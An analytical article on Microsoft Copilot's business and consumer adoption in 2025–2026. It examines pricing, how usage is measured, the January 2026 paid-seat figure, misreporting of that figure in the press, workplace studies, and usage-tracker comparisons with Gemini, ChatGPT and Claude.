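# Competitive pressure on Microsoft Copilot from Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Cowork in early 2026

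## Microsoft's Copilot products and how their use is counted

On 17 March 2026 Microsoft put the consumer and business versions of Copilot, its AI assistant, under one executive, Jacob Andreou. *Microsoft rejigs Copilot teams, freeing up AI chief for superintelligence push* (Sophia, 2026), a Reuters report, described Microsoft as rushing to improve Copilot and get more people to use it, with Google and Anthropic among its competitors.

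Microsoft sells several products called Copilot to different buyers, and it reports their use in units that can't be added together. Whether Copilot had too few users therefore depends on the product and on what counts as using it.

### The products that share the name

Most of the argument concerns Microsoft 365 Copilot. Companies subscribe to Microsoft 365 to use Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams, and Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant inside those programs that can search a worker's own mail, files and meetings, then draft or summarise from them. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats*, gives the list price as $30 per user per month, which the employer pays on top of the Microsoft 365 subscription. Firms with up to 300 users could buy an edition with the same features for $252 per user per year, or $21 a month, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft Launches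 Cheaper Microsoft 365 Copilot Business, AI Add-On for Small Organizations*. It is less clear what customers actually paid. Foley mentions recent discounting, while SAMexpert's guide for software buyers, *Microsoft 365 Copilot licensing*, describes lasting discounts as hard to negotiate.

Copilot Chat costs nothing extra for people whose employer subscribes to Microsoft 365. It answers from the web and from files the user provides, and by December 2025 it could also use some information from the user's inbox and calendar (Microsoft, 2025). It also appears inside the Office programs, so an employee without a Copilot licence can still have Copilot open next to a Word document. On its October 2025 earnings call, Microsoft (2025) listed growing use of Copilot Chat among the costs holding back margins in its office-software segment.

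Individuals can use consumer Copilot free with a Microsoft account, as an app, on the web and in Windows. To use it inside Word or Excel, they need a subscription, which Microsoft (2025) priced in the US at $9.99 a month for one person, $12.99 for a family and $19.99 for Premium, the plan with the highest usage limits. Only the subscription's owner can use the AI features, even on a plan for six people.

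GitHub Copilot suggests and writes code for programmers. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, offered a limited free version and charged individuals $10 or $39 a month. Organisations paid $19 per user for the Business plan and, according to GitHub's price table, $39 per seat for the Enterprise plan. GitHub Copilot shares little with Microsoft 365 Copilot except the name, and SAMexpert's *GitHub Copilot licensing guide* (2026) lists separate contracts, prices and billing. The 15 million paid seats that Microsoft (2026) announced for Microsoft 365 Copilot in January therefore exclude the 4.7 million paying GitHub Copilot subscribers it announced on the same call.

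The models behind Microsoft's office products come largely from other companies. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, supplies the GPT models that power Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, which contracted in October 2025 to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, is also a supplier and cloud customer, and since January 2026 it has competed with Microsoft through Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. Google competes with Microsoft 365 through its Workspace office suite and with Copilot through its Gemini assistant.

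### Per-user selling and the bundle

Microsoft sells its office programs as a suite, with a subscription for each user, called a seat. A company pays for each employee's seat every month, regardless of how much the employee uses the programs. By January 2026, Microsoft had over 450 million business seats.

Microsoft can launch a product in an unusual way, by adding it to a software suite that customers already use. The next update then shows a new button to employees who never asked for it. They are already signed in, and their IT department has already approved Microsoft as a supplier. Because the button appears without anyone choosing it, its presence is not evidence that anyone uses it.

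Consumer subscriptions are the clearest case of customers paying for Copilot whether or not they use it. In January 2025, Microsoft added Copilot to its Personal and Family plans, which gave most of its 84 million consumer subscribers the assistant, and raised the US price by $3 a month (Microsoft, 2025). Existing subscribers who did not want it had to move to a different plan. In the last quarter of 2025, revenue from consumer subscriptions rose 29% while the number of subscriptions rose 6%, and Microsoft attributed the revenue growth to higher revenue per user. Heavy use was hardly possible on the ordinary plans, whose allowance heise online's *Microsoft 365* put at 60 interactions a month around the launch of Premium in October 2025.

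Microsoft 365 Copilot, the paid business product, was an extra purchase in early 2026, so each company had to decide whether it was worth another $30 a month for a given employee. The bundle could help sales only indirectly, by letting staff try Copilot Chat for free first, and Foley concluded that this had not guaranteed mass upgrades. Jim Gaynor, an analyst at Foley's firm, Directions on Microsoft, noted Microsoft's history of relying on suites and bundles until it eventually wins, but doubted that its old products could still cover the costs of AI.

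Raising prices generally is an easier way for Microsoft to raise money than selling Copilot seat by seat. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft 365 Exceeds 450 Million Commercial Paid Seats* (2026) calculates that an average of $2 more a month from 450 million users would bring in $10.8 billion a year, twice what the 15 million paid Copilot seats would bring in at full list price. Microsoft had already announced price increases for July 2026.

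Google had gone further in bundling AI with its subscriptions. Neowin's *Microsoft 365 users get free Copilot Chat integration* reports that Google opened Gemini to all Workspace customers in early 2025 in return for a slightly higher subscription price. Microsoft was then charging $30 for similar help that Google, its main rival in office software, included.

### What counts as a user

A paid seat is a licence that a customer has bought for one named person, so the number of paid seats measures sales. Monthly active users are the people who use a product at least once in a month, and daily active users are those who use it on a given day. If a product has many monthly users but few daily ones, people know about it but do not need it very often.

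In October 2025 Microsoft announced 150 million monthly active users for its family of Copilots, a total that includes office workers, programmers, hospital staff and people at home. In January 2026 it said Microsoft 365 Copilot had ten times as many daily active users as a year earlier. It gave only this growth rate and not the starting figure, so nobody outside the company can calculate the number of daily users.

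Outsiders use other measures, which also have limitations. Share of web visits is the portion of all visits to AI assistants' websites that go to one assistant. It works reasonably well for assistants that people open in a browser, but it misses Copilot use inside Excel or Teams. First-choice share is the percentage of survey respondents who name one assistant as the one they turn to first. It comes closest to measuring preference, but only if respondents have several assistants to choose from, since an employee whose company blocks every assistant except Copilot will name Copilot.

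Managers can track employees' usage on Microsoft's Copilot Dashboard, which defines an active user as an employee who has taken at least one intentional action with Copilot in the previous 28 days. According to Microsoft's guide to a related usage report, submitting a single prompt counts, but opening the Copilot pane in Word does not. Since December 2025, viewing meeting notes generated by Copilot's Facilitator feature has also counted. A company that wants a stricter rule, such as at least one active day every week, can choose one in another of Microsoft's reports.

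For a finer picture, Microsoft's *Copilot Usage Segments* sorts licence holders into tiers by their behaviour over the past 12 weeks:

- Non-users have taken no action at all.
- Low users have taken at least one.
- Novice users average at least one action a week.
- Habitual users have used Copilot in at least 9 of the 12 weeks.
- Power users meet the habitual standard and also average 15 or more actions a week.

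The nine-week rule is based on research that found habits take 66 days to form on average, and it allows three weeks' slack for holidays and other breaks. A user can reach the habitual tier with only nine prompts in three months if they fall in nine different weeks, while someone who sends 200 prompts in one fortnight and then stops is classed as a novice. Microsoft defends the emphasis on regularity with its own data, in which consistent users were more likely to keep using Copilot and used more of its features than heavy but irregular users. It classes a company where fewer than 20% of employees are power users as still in its "initial rollout". Managers had to wait for a power-user view in the dashboard itself, which Microsoft's product roadmap entry *RM560705* (2026) dates to August 2026.

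Microsoft also gives each company an AI adoption score out of 100. Microsoft's *AI adoption category in Adoption Score* sets a target of 12 active days out of 28, or three a week. A person with eight active days scores 8/12 × 100, or about 67, and the company's score is the average over all licence holders.

A hypothetical firm has 1,000 Copilot licences. Over four weeks, 150 of its employees don't use Copilot at all, and 500 use it on two days each. Another 250 use it on six days, including at least one day every week. The last 100 use it on 16 of the 20 working days, for about 20 actions a week. If this pattern holds for 12 weeks, the measures are as follows.

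| Measure | Result for the invented firm |
|---|---|
| Paid seats | 1,000 |
| Active users over 28 days | 850 (85%) |
| Habitual and power users together | 350 (35%) |
| Daily active users, average working day | 205 (20.5%) |
| Power users | 100 (10%) |
| AI adoption score | 31 out of 100 |

The daily figure is the total days of use (500 × 2 + 250 × 6 + 100 × 16 = 4,100) divided by 20 working days. All of these results are correct. A salesman could cite 85% adoption, while the finance director could reply that the firm pays $30,000 a month at list price, or $300 for every power user. If only about 20 people had used Copilot on an average day a year earlier, the salesman could also accurately say that daily use had grown tenfold.

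A firm can have a high active rate even when few of its employees use Copilot on most working days. ACORD's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Usage Update* describes a small organisation where 92 of 93 licence holders (98.9%) were active over a month. Only two of them had used Copilot on 21 or more of the past 28 days, the level ACORD calls near-daily. That standard is too strict, since four weeks contain only 20 ordinary working days. Another 14 had used it on 16 to 20 days, so 16 of the 93 (17%) used Copilot on most working days.

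Shallow use is not limited to Copilot. In *Adoption Telemetry*, Young (2026) points out that dashboards count both an employee who samples an assistant twice a week and one whose job it has transformed as active users. He cites tracking of more than 120,000 workers by ActivTrak, a workforce-analytics company, which covered AI tools in general. It found that 82% of AI users kept using AI from one quarter to the next, but only about 2% reached a level where it was consistently part of their work. A low daily count for Copilot therefore cannot by itself show that its users have switched to Gemini or Claude, because many of them may hardly be using any assistant.

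### Chatbots and agents

In the memo that announced the March reorganization, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote that AI products were moving from answering questions, as chatbots do, to "executing multi-step tasks", as agents do using tools and files. In *Announcing Copilot leadership update*, Nadella and Suleyman give this shift as the reason for building Copilot as one system.

Suppose a department head wants to know which of 40 supplier invoices went over budget, and to email the managers responsible. With a chatbot, she uploads the invoices a few at a time and asks for the amounts. She then copies the answers into a spreadsheet and compares them with the budget herself. The chatbot can draft an email, but she has to address and send a version to each manager.

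With an agent, she gives one instruction and grants access to the invoice folder, the budget file and her mail. The agent opens the files, builds the spreadsheet, marks the overruns and drafts the emails, then waits for her approval before sending them. This saves her more time, but she sees less of the work. If the agent reads euros as dollars on the twelfth invoice, the mistake goes into the spreadsheet and then into an email, and she will catch it only if she goes back to the invoice.

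Microsoft 365 Copilot already had agent features before the reorganization. By January 2026 it included Researcher, an agent for longer investigations, and an Agent Mode in Word, Excel and PowerPoint that could build and revise whole documents.

Agents also make usage harder to count and to price. The department head's single instruction replaces a string of prompts, so the number of prompts can fall while Copilot does more of her work. A flat monthly fee also suits agents poorly, because one long task can use far more computing than a day of ordinary chat. By November 2026, under the plans described in Microsoft's *Flexible Copilot plans for every organization*, the licence fee covered chat and help inside the Office programs, while Microsoft charged by use for Copilot Cowork, its agent for longer office tasks.

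## The 15 million paid seats Microsoft reported in January 2026

Microsoft made Microsoft 365 Copilot generally available to businesses in November 2023 but published no sales total for more than two years. In January 2025 it disclosed a growth multiple instead, which Fortune (2025) reported as a tenfold increase in seats over 18 months. Thurrott's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Has Only 8 Million Paying Subscribers* relays a leaked total of about 8 million, which the newsletter writer Ed Zitron attributed to an anonymous source.

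On 28 January 2026, presenting results for the last quarter of 2025, Nadella reported 15 million paid Copilot seats, the first number he had given. On the same call, Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, said Microsoft 365 had over 450 million business seats. According to Office 365 for IT Pros, it had 446 million three months earlier.

### What the seats were worth

After about 26 months on sale, employers had bought Copilot for 15 million of the 450 million people whose Microsoft 365 subscriptions they were already paying for, or 3.3%. The share among office workers was probably higher, because the 450 million includes frontline staff, such as shop assistants and nurses, who spend little of their day in Word or Excel. Hood named frontline workers and smaller firms as the main sources of recent growth in business seats.

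At the list price of $30 a month, 15 million seats would bring in $5.4 billion a year. Microsoft does not publish Copilot's revenue, and the true figure was almost certainly lower. If a third of the seats had gone to small firms at $21 a month, the total would be about $4.9 billion. If all the seats had instead sold at an average discount of 20% from the $30 price, it would be $4.3 billion.

Microsoft's revenue for the quarter was $81.3 billion. At full list price, the 15 million Copilot seats would account for $1.35 billion of that, or 1.7%. Hood credited Copilot and E5, Microsoft's top office suite, with helping to raise the average revenue from each business user, but she did not separate their effects.

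Microsoft's capital expenditures in the same three months were $37.5 billion, equal to nearly seven years of Copilot sales at list price. Copilot accounts for only part of that spending. About two thirds went on short-lived equipment, mainly processors, which Microsoft also uses to serve its Azure cloud customers and its own researchers. Microsoft's backlog of contracted work still to be delivered stood at $625 billion, of which about 45%, or $281 billion, came from OpenAI. OpenAI's contracts were therefore worth about fifty times a year of Copilot sales, although OpenAI will spread its payments over several years.

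Microsoft was nevertheless giving Copilot priority over its Azure cloud business. Processors were scarce, and Hood told analysts that Microsoft first met the needs of Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot, then those of its research teams, and sold what remained through Azure. Azure had grown 39%, and she said it would have grown over 40% if it had received all the graphics processors that came online in the previous two quarters. Nadella defended the choice by saying that a Copilot customer also brings profit over many years, in a business that is new to Microsoft. Analysts at the bank UBS wrote that shareholders had not yet shown that they accepted the trade-off, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Microsoft’s pivotal AI product is running into big problems* (February 2026).

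### Growth rates without starting points

Nearly all of Nadella's other Copilot figures were growth rates. He called it a record quarter for seat additions, "up over 160% year-over-year". The percentage applies to the seats Microsoft added during the quarter, but Office 365 for IT Pros read it as growth in the total, which would imply fewer than 6 million seats a year earlier. Microsoft did not publish the number of seats added in either quarter. Additions could have risen from 1 million to 2.6 million, for example, or from 2 million to 5.2 million.

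The tenfold rise in daily active users also lacks a starting figure, but the seat count helps to estimate its upper limit. If only licence holders count, Copilot had at most 15 million daily users in January 2026, and therefore at most 1.5 million a year earlier. Tenfold growth is much easier from that base than from 10 million. Nadella did not say whether the daily user figure included people who use only the free Copilot Chat. If it did, the limit does not hold, and some of the growth came from people whose employers had not bought them a Copilot seat.

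Conversations per user doubled over the year. Because this is an average, a minority of enthusiasts could have raised it while everyone else's use stayed the same. The doubling could also mean a rise from two conversations a week to four, or from twenty to forty.

The number of customers with more than 35,000 seats tripled, again from an undisclosed base. Microsoft named eight of these customers. The advertising group Publicis bought over 95,000 seats, for nearly all its employees, and Fiserv, ING, NASA, Westpac, the US Department of the Interior and the universities of Kentucky and Manchester each bought more than 35,000. Together they account for at least 340,000 seats, a little over 2% of the total. Their purchases are good evidence that some very large employers had gone well past the trial stage, but weaker evidence about the employees, who did not make the decision.

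Daily users of the consumer Copilot app, which is separate from the 15 million business seats, nearly tripled. Jacobs noted in *Satya Nadella argues that Microsoft's AI bet is paying off* that Nadella gave no user numbers for the app either.

Nadella said that Purview, Microsoft's tool for keeping compliance records, audited 24 billion Copilot interactions in the quarter, nine times as many as a year earlier. Office 365 for IT Pros called the statistic meaningless as a guide to how active Microsoft 365 Copilot users are. The total would average about 25 interactions per working day for each of the 15 million seats, including unused ones, so it presumably includes free users or events other than a person typing a request.

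Microsoft's accounts offer a better sign that Copilot use was growing. Hood listed growing Copilot usage among the costs that held back profit margins in the office-software business. Each answer Copilot gives takes computing power, so an unused seat costs Microsoft very little to serve.

### Errors in the coverage

News outlets soon reported the 3.3% as a different statistic. The Register wrote that only 3.3% of users "who touch Copilot Chat" pay for it, and Briefly's *Microsoft reveals just 3.3% of Copilot Chat users pay for it* reproduced the passage. Windows Central's *Only 3.3% of Microsoft 365 users pay for Copilot despite billion-dollar investments* repeated the claim. TechRadar went further and described the 450 million as free users, though all of them have paid Microsoft 365 seats.

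Nobody outside Microsoft can calculate what share of Copilot Chat users have a paid licence, because Nadella said only that there were "multiples more" Chat users than paid seats. If there were three times as many Chat users as paid seats, or 45 million, 25% of the 60 million business users would have a licence. If there were ten times as many, the share would be 9%. The 3.3% figure is a share of all business seats, so it mostly counts people who may never have opened Copilot. This matters for judging the product, because a 3.3% share of Chat users would suggest that 29 out of every 30 had tried the free version without it leading to a purchase.

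Some pages give 16.1 million seats instead of 15 million. AlphaStreet's *Microsoft’s 16M Copilot Seats Milestone* (2026) attributes the higher number to Nadella on the January call, but the transcript has 15 million, and several of the article's other figures are also wrong.

| Figure for the quarter | Microsoft's transcript | AlphaStreet |
|---|---|---|
| Paid Microsoft 365 Copilot seats | 15 million | 16.1 million |
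| Microsoft 365 business seats | over 450 million | over 415 million |
| Total revenue | $81.3 billion | $83.4 billion |
| Paid GitHub Copilot subscribers | over 4.7 million | 5.2 million |
| Daily users of Microsoft 365 Copilot | no number, only "10X" | over 12 million |

In the last row, AlphaStreet divides 12 million daily users by 16.1 million seats and estimates that about 75% of seats are in use on a given day. Nadella's remarks include neither the 12 million nor the 75%. This row could mislead readers the most, because 75% daily use would be an excellent result for office software and would answer most of the doubts about Copilot.

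### Whether employees used the seats

Citi Research analysts wrote that some companies were using only about 10% of the Copilot seats they paid for, The Wall Street Journal reported. Retellings tend to omit the qualifier "some companies." TechFinitive's *Microsoft is pushing Copilot AI hard; figures suggest users are less convinced* says Citi found that only 10% of all Copilot seats are in use, a much broader claim.

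Microsoft disputed the finding and told TechFinitive that most paid seats were in use. Jared Spataro, its chief marketing officer for AI at work, told the Journal that daily use had grown tenfold but declined to give specific figures. Citi and Microsoft could both be right, since a few customers could leave nine in ten seats idle while most seats elsewhere get some use. "In use" may also include very light use, as Microsoft's Copilot Dashboard counts an employee as active after one deliberate action in 28 days.

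In private, Nadella and his deputies warned that plenty of employees at large paying companies had not been using Copilot very much, according to Holmes, a reporter at The Information. Their warning deserves more weight than the Citi note because they can see the usage data and have good reason to prefer the opposite conclusion. Microsoft responded by offering some large customers money for staff training when they bought many seats.

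Citi's analysts blamed "disorganized data silos" for some of the trouble. Copilot's answers may be useless if half of a client's paperwork sits in a system it cannot search or exists in contradictory versions.

The Journal's sources said Microsoft's customer surveys found that people were confused by the many versions of Copilot, and some users had long resented it popping up in documents and in the browser. The versions also worked badly together. About a year earlier, Nadella had sent a frustrated email to a senior executive after the business version of Copilot, running in Microsoft's Edge browser, could not help him with the public web page he had open. Microsoft fixed that fault, but similar ones persisted. Spataro said the company deliberately kept the business and consumer versions apart so that people's work and personal information would not mix. In a survey that also covered Google's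 Gemini, some people who had switched away from Copilot said they did so because of better quality elsewhere.

Inside Microsoft, adoption in the sales organisation rose from about 20% to more than 70% in a year. Microsoft had also told managers to ask about AI use in performance discussions. Few customers could push their staff that hard, so the 70% is a poor guide to adoption at an ordinary company that hands out licences without pressing people to use them.

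### Studies inside workplaces

Microsoft funded training for public employees in North Carolina, among others, and the state's transport department has produced one of the few before-and-after studies of Copilot. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (Shoghli, Banani Ardecani and Mohamadi Hezaveh, 2026) followed an eight-week pilot there in 2025, in which 175 of the department's about 11,000 employees took part. They answered a questionnaire, completed one to two hours of compulsory training, and then used Copilot in their normal work with further training each week. In the final week they answered a matching questionnaire. The researchers could pair the answers of 133 people and dropped nine who had ticked the same box throughout, which left 124.

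Each score is an average on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral.

| What the employees rated | Before | After | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 3.85 | 3.62 | Yes |
| Ease of use | 3.60 | 3.69 | No |
| Intention to use it | 3.80 | 3.88 | No |
| Trust | 3.20 | 3.24 | No |

Employees rated how useful they expected Copilot to be in the first questionnaire and how useful they had found it in the second. The lower second rating therefore shows that Copilot fell short of expectations, not that it became less helpful over the eight weeks. The average rating was still on the useful side of neutral, and employees' intention to use Copilot held up. Drafting messages and summarising stayed fairly steady as uses, while work on data, charts and presentations dropped off once people had tried it.

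Shoghli and colleagues also sorted the employees by their initial attitudes. By the end, 68% of the 19 most enthusiastic employees, whom they call Champions, had become less enthusiastic, and 40% of the 35 Skeptics had become more positive. Some of this movement is probably a statistical effect, since people who give extreme answers once tend to give milder ones the next time. The study had no comparison group without Copilot, and it relied on self-reported use.

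An older study found opinion moving the other way. The Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, a German research organisation with around 32,000 employees, gave 550 of them Copilot licences in May 2024. Schmidt, Petzolt and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Knowledge Work*, surveyed 106 licence holders at the end of 2024 and 90 in spring 2025. On a scale from −3 to +3, scientists' rating of Copilot's usefulness rose from 0.42 to 1.09. Administrative staff's rating rose from 0.94 to 1.35, but a change that small in a group of that size could be due to chance.

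Fewer than one in five licence holders answered each survey, and mostly different people answered the two. Employees who had given up on Copilot may have stopped replying. Microsoft also updated Copilot eight times between November 2024 and April 2025, so the effects of practice are hard to separate from those of a better product. The version respondents judged is long out of date.

The German and American results are compatible. The North Carolina employees gave their first ratings before they had access, whereas the Fraunhofer staff had held licences for about six months. People may well expect too much at first, lower their expectations in the first weeks, and then slowly find the tasks that Copilot does well. In both studies, it was most dependable for routine text.

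In *AI in the Enterprise*, Microsoft researchers Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) classified 175,274 requests typed into the chat part of Microsoft 365 Copilot during one week in February 2026, along with 105,000 whole conversations from about the same days. A language model sorted the data, and no person read the raw text. Looking for information and improving existing text made up almost 60% of requests, and editing alone made up nearly a quarter. The researchers estimate that 82–89% of use was for work.

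This rules out the idea that employees mostly play with Copilot. It can't show whether companies use the seats they buy, because the sample mixes free and paid users and leaves out licence holders who never open Copilot. The sample also excludes work that Copilot does directly in a document or an email, such as summarising a thread in Outlook, which is much of what the paid version is for.

### Slow growth or an unwanted product

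Business software often spreads slowly, and several analysts saw nothing unusual in Copilot's pace. Forrester's *The Copilot Reality Check*, based on conversations with dozens of technology and data executives in early 2026, found most companies still running trials and 12–18 months away from using Copilot at scale. One Australian bank had tested it with a few hundred licences to check costs and the state of its data before deciding whether to buy more. Forrester's research also covered Copilot in Microsoft's sales and customer-service software, so its timetable is only a rough guide to Microsoft 365 Copilot. Jack Gold, an independent analyst quoted in Briefly's *Microsoft touts M365 Copilot momentum, claims 15M paid users*, said that businesses hesitated to add another expense before they knew how it would affect productivity. Many also had to work around existing contracts and renewal dates,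 as they had when they first moved to Microsoft 365.

Microsoft had encouraged people to expect more. In January 2024, two months after the launch, Nadella said that companies were adopting Copilot "much faster" than they had adopted Microsoft's E3 and E5 office suites, as CRN's *GitHub Code Pilot Tool Is Company’s Most Mature GenAI Product* reported.

Greg DeMichillie, an analyst at Directions on Microsoft, compared Copilot with ChatGPT, for which OpenAI had claimed roughly 35 million paying users by the summer of 2025, without an office suite to attract them. Foley reports that he concluded Office "isn't much of an advantage" in getting people to pay for AI, though he allowed that Microsoft might just have integrated Copilot badly. However, most of those 35 million were consumers, who can subscribe in a minute, while a company has to complete legal, security and budget reviews first.

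Microsoft preferred to compare business sales. It told TechFinitive that OpenAI had 7 million workplace seats, Google had about 8 million for Gemini, and Anthropic had 300,000 business customers. Copilot's 15 million seats were about twice the total for either OpenAI or Google. The Anthropic figure can't be compared with seat counts, because one business customer may have thousands of users. The two-to-one lead is also less impressive than it looks, because Microsoft was selling to companies that already used its software throughout their workforce.

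Price alone cannot explain why so few companies had bought Copilot widely. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Passes 30 Million Paid Seats* (Law, 2026) cites a trial at NHS England that reported a saving of 43 minutes a day. If an employee costs $40 an hour, 43 minutes are worth about $29, so the savings from a little over one day would cover Copilot's monthly price. An employer that expected this saving from all its staff would buy everyone a seat. Most had not, which suggests that they doubted the savings, expected them only in certain jobs, or saw no way to turn spare minutes into money.

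Copilot seems to have been a moderately useful product that many employees could do without, sold to employers who were still working out which of their staff needed it. The North Carolina employees were disappointed but still planned to keep using Copilot, and by July 2026 the number of paid seats had passed 30 million, according to Microsoft's *The next measure of AI momentum is work transformed* (2026). Calling it "a product people do not want" therefore overstates the evidence. But slow purchasing does not explain the seats that companies had paid for and left idle.

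Claude Cowork had almost no effect on the January figures. Anthropic launched it on 12 January 2026, after the quarter had ended and 16 days before Nadella announced the 15 million seats. Google, by contrast, had been including Gemini in its office subscriptions for about a year.

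## Google's Gemini and the assistants people choose

Gemini is Google's name for both its AI models and the assistant that runs on them. The basic assistant is free on the web and as a phone app, and Google also builds it into Android, the Chrome browser, Search and the Workspace office programs. Like Microsoft, Google could offer its assistant to the very large number of people who already used its other products. By early 2026, far more people were using Gemini than Microsoft's consumer Copilot.

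### How Gemini grew

Court documents cited by 9to5Google (2025) put the Gemini app at 90 million monthly active users in October 2024 and 350 million in March 2025. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, reported over 650 million in October 2025 (Pichai, 2025) and over 750 million on 4 February 2026 (Pichai, 2026, *Q4 earnings call*). In October 2026 he announced that the app had reached 1 billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, gives that as a monthly figure.

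9to5Google interprets these counts as covering only the standalone app, on phones and on the web. If so, they exclude people who use Gemini's models through Search, where the chat-style AI Mode alone had over 75 million daily users in October 2025.

Much of Gemini's growth came before the products that earned it good reviews. Gemini added about 300 million monthly users between March and October 2025, or about 43 million a month, before Gemini 3 was released. In September, Google credited its image generator, Nano Banana, with bringing in 23 million new users.

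Google released Gemini 3 in late 2025, along with Nano Banana Pro, an improved image generator whose realistic pictures spread widely online. Gemini 3 beat competing models on benchmark tests, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Alphabet's 2026 capex forecast soars*. *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared an eight-week "code red" in December and told staff to concentrate on core products. Altman's reaction is better evidence of Gemini 3's quality than Google's own praise, since he had no reason to flatter a competitor.

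After Gemini 3, Gemini added its next 100 million monthly users in about three months, or 33 million a month, which was no faster than before. But use did grow faster. Pichai reported "significantly higher engagement per user", and visits to Gemini's website rose 28% in December while ChatGPT's fell by nearly 6%, according to Similarweb's web traffic estimates, which Nolan quotes.

### Gemini at work

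Google includes Gemini in Workspace, its suite of Gmail, Docs and other office programs. It also sells employers Gemini Enterprise, a separate platform for searching a company's information and running agents.

Google launched Gemini Enterprise in October 2025 and claimed 2 million subscribers at 700 companies by the end of that month. By February 2026 it had sold more than 8 million paid seats to more than 2,800 companies. Both work out to about 2,860 seats per company, so Google grew by signing up more customers of about the same average size. Some of the first 2 million subscribers had probably moved from an older Google product, since that is a large number to sign up within weeks of a launch.

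Google reached 8 million seats in four months, while Microsoft took about 26 months to reach 15 million Copilot seats, but the two counts cover different things. The nearest equivalent to Microsoft 365 Copilot is the Gemini inside Gmail and Docs, and Pichai didn't say how many people use it. Nobody outside Google can say whether employees with access to it use it.

Pichai (2026) said in July, in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, that nearly 90% of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue, used Gemini Enterprise, though a company could count as a user if only one team used it. Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI*, a survey of US businesses from the same month, found Gemini approved or in active use at 55% of organisations, ChatGPT at 48% and Copilot at 45%. Copilot came first among organisations with 1,000 or more employees, so Microsoft was still ahead with the customers who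 buy the most seats. However, 36% of the largest companies were open to replacing a main AI platform within the year.

### What the trackers counted

Three analytics companies published usage figures for the assistants around the time of Microsoft's reorganization. All three estimate usage from samples because they have no access to Google's or Microsoft's own records.

*Microsoft Adds More Copilots to Help Copilot Copilot* (Siegler, 2026) quotes Sensor Tower's estimates of each app's daily users, which CNBC published. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) gives each app's share of the combined daily users of seven leading chatbot apps. Windows Latest (2026) has the fullest account of Similarweb's figures for shares of visits to AI websites.

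| Measure | ChatGPT | Gemini | Copilot | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor Tower: daily app users, February 2026 | 440 million | 82 million | 6 million | 9 million (March) |
| Apptopia: share of daily app users worldwide, February 2026 | 57% | 25% | not given | not given |
| Apptopia: share of daily app users in the US, February 2026 | 42% | 25% | about 10% | nearly 4% |
| Similarweb: share of web visits, 2 January 2026 | 64.5% | 21.5% | 1.1% | 2.0% |

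None of these figures includes use of Copilot inside the Office programs, and Apptopia states that it counted only the consumer app. The figures are good evidence that few people chose Copilot as a general chatbot, but they provide almost no evidence about the 15 million business seats. They understate Gemini's use too, because Similarweb doesn't count AI answers on Google's search page.

Similarweb also doesn't count use of Copilot's Windows app. Windows Latest found more than 71,000 reviews of that app in Microsoft's store, compared with about 2,000 for ChatGPT's, and thought Copilot probably had more users there. But Copilot comes installed with Windows and had been in the store longer, so the number of reviews is a poor measure of how many people wanted it.

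The trackers also differ over how close Gemini was to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 5.4 times as many daily users as Gemini by Sensor Tower's numbers, but 2.3 times as many by Apptopia's worldwide shares for the same month. Copilot's position is just as uncertain. It had about 7% as many daily users as Gemini by Sensor Tower's count and about 40% as many by Apptopia's US shares. That gap may exist because Copilot is more popular in the US than elsewhere, but none of these ratios is strong evidence on its own.

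UC Today's *Copilot’s Weekly Engagement Now Matches Outlook and Teams* cites Sensor Tower's figure of 6 million users alongside the growth rates Nadella had been announcing. If that figure is about right and Microsoft counts users in a similar way, the consumer app had nearly tripled from little more than 2 million.

DeskTime (2026), which makes time-tracking software, found that the office workers it tracked in early 2026 spent 74.71% of their time in AI tools on ChatGPT, 14.38% on Gemini and 8.56% on Claude. Copilot and all other tools together accounted for less than 2.4%, although software that records which program is open may well log Copilot use in Word as time in Word.

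Claude had 9 million daily users in March, after weeks of unusual publicity. Anthropic had refused to let the US government use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and in late February the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Recon Analytics, a research firm that surveys US adults every week, found that awareness of Claude began to climb steeply in February, but it notes that the timing does not establish the cause.

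Apptopia gives the dispute less credit for Claude's success, which it attributes mostly to a better product and paid promotion. Claude reached first place in Apple's US app store on 28 February, but it had been climbing since late January. Apptopia also found that Claude's churn, the rate at which users drop an app, fell from 55% in August 2025 to 36% in February. Most of that improvement must have come before the dispute, so it doesn't show whether the people who arrived because of the news stayed. Counts of daily app users also don't show how many of them used Claude Cowork.

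### First choice and second choice

Recon also produced the survey result most damaging to Copilot. In February 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported Recon's findings from more than 150,000 US respondents. The share of paying users whose first choice was Copilot fell from 18.8% in July 2025 to 11.5% in January 2026, while Gemini's share rose from 12.8% to 15.7%.

It is unclear who the "paying users" are. Landymore, in *Microsoft's AI Efforts Are Faceplanting*, describes the Copilot figure as a share of Copilot's own subscribers, which would mean that nearly nine in ten of them preferred another assistant. The percentages make more sense as shares of everyone who pays for any AI assistant, because the Copilot and Gemini figures can then be compared directly. That reading is less damaging to Microsoft, but it would still mean that Copilot went from ahead of Gemini to behind it in six months.

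Recon later published its own figures on AI use at work. In June 2026, about 9% of all respondents asked where they use AI named Copilot among their top three tools for work, and about 4% named it first. Recon calls this "the profile of a product people have rather than a product people pick". Gemini had the same profile, with 19% naming it among their top three and about 8% naming it first. For both products, a little over two fifths of the mentions were first choices, compared with nearly three quarters for ChatGPT (21% out of 29%). Gemini therefore had about twice as many work users as Copilot in this survey, but there is no sign that they were more attached to it.

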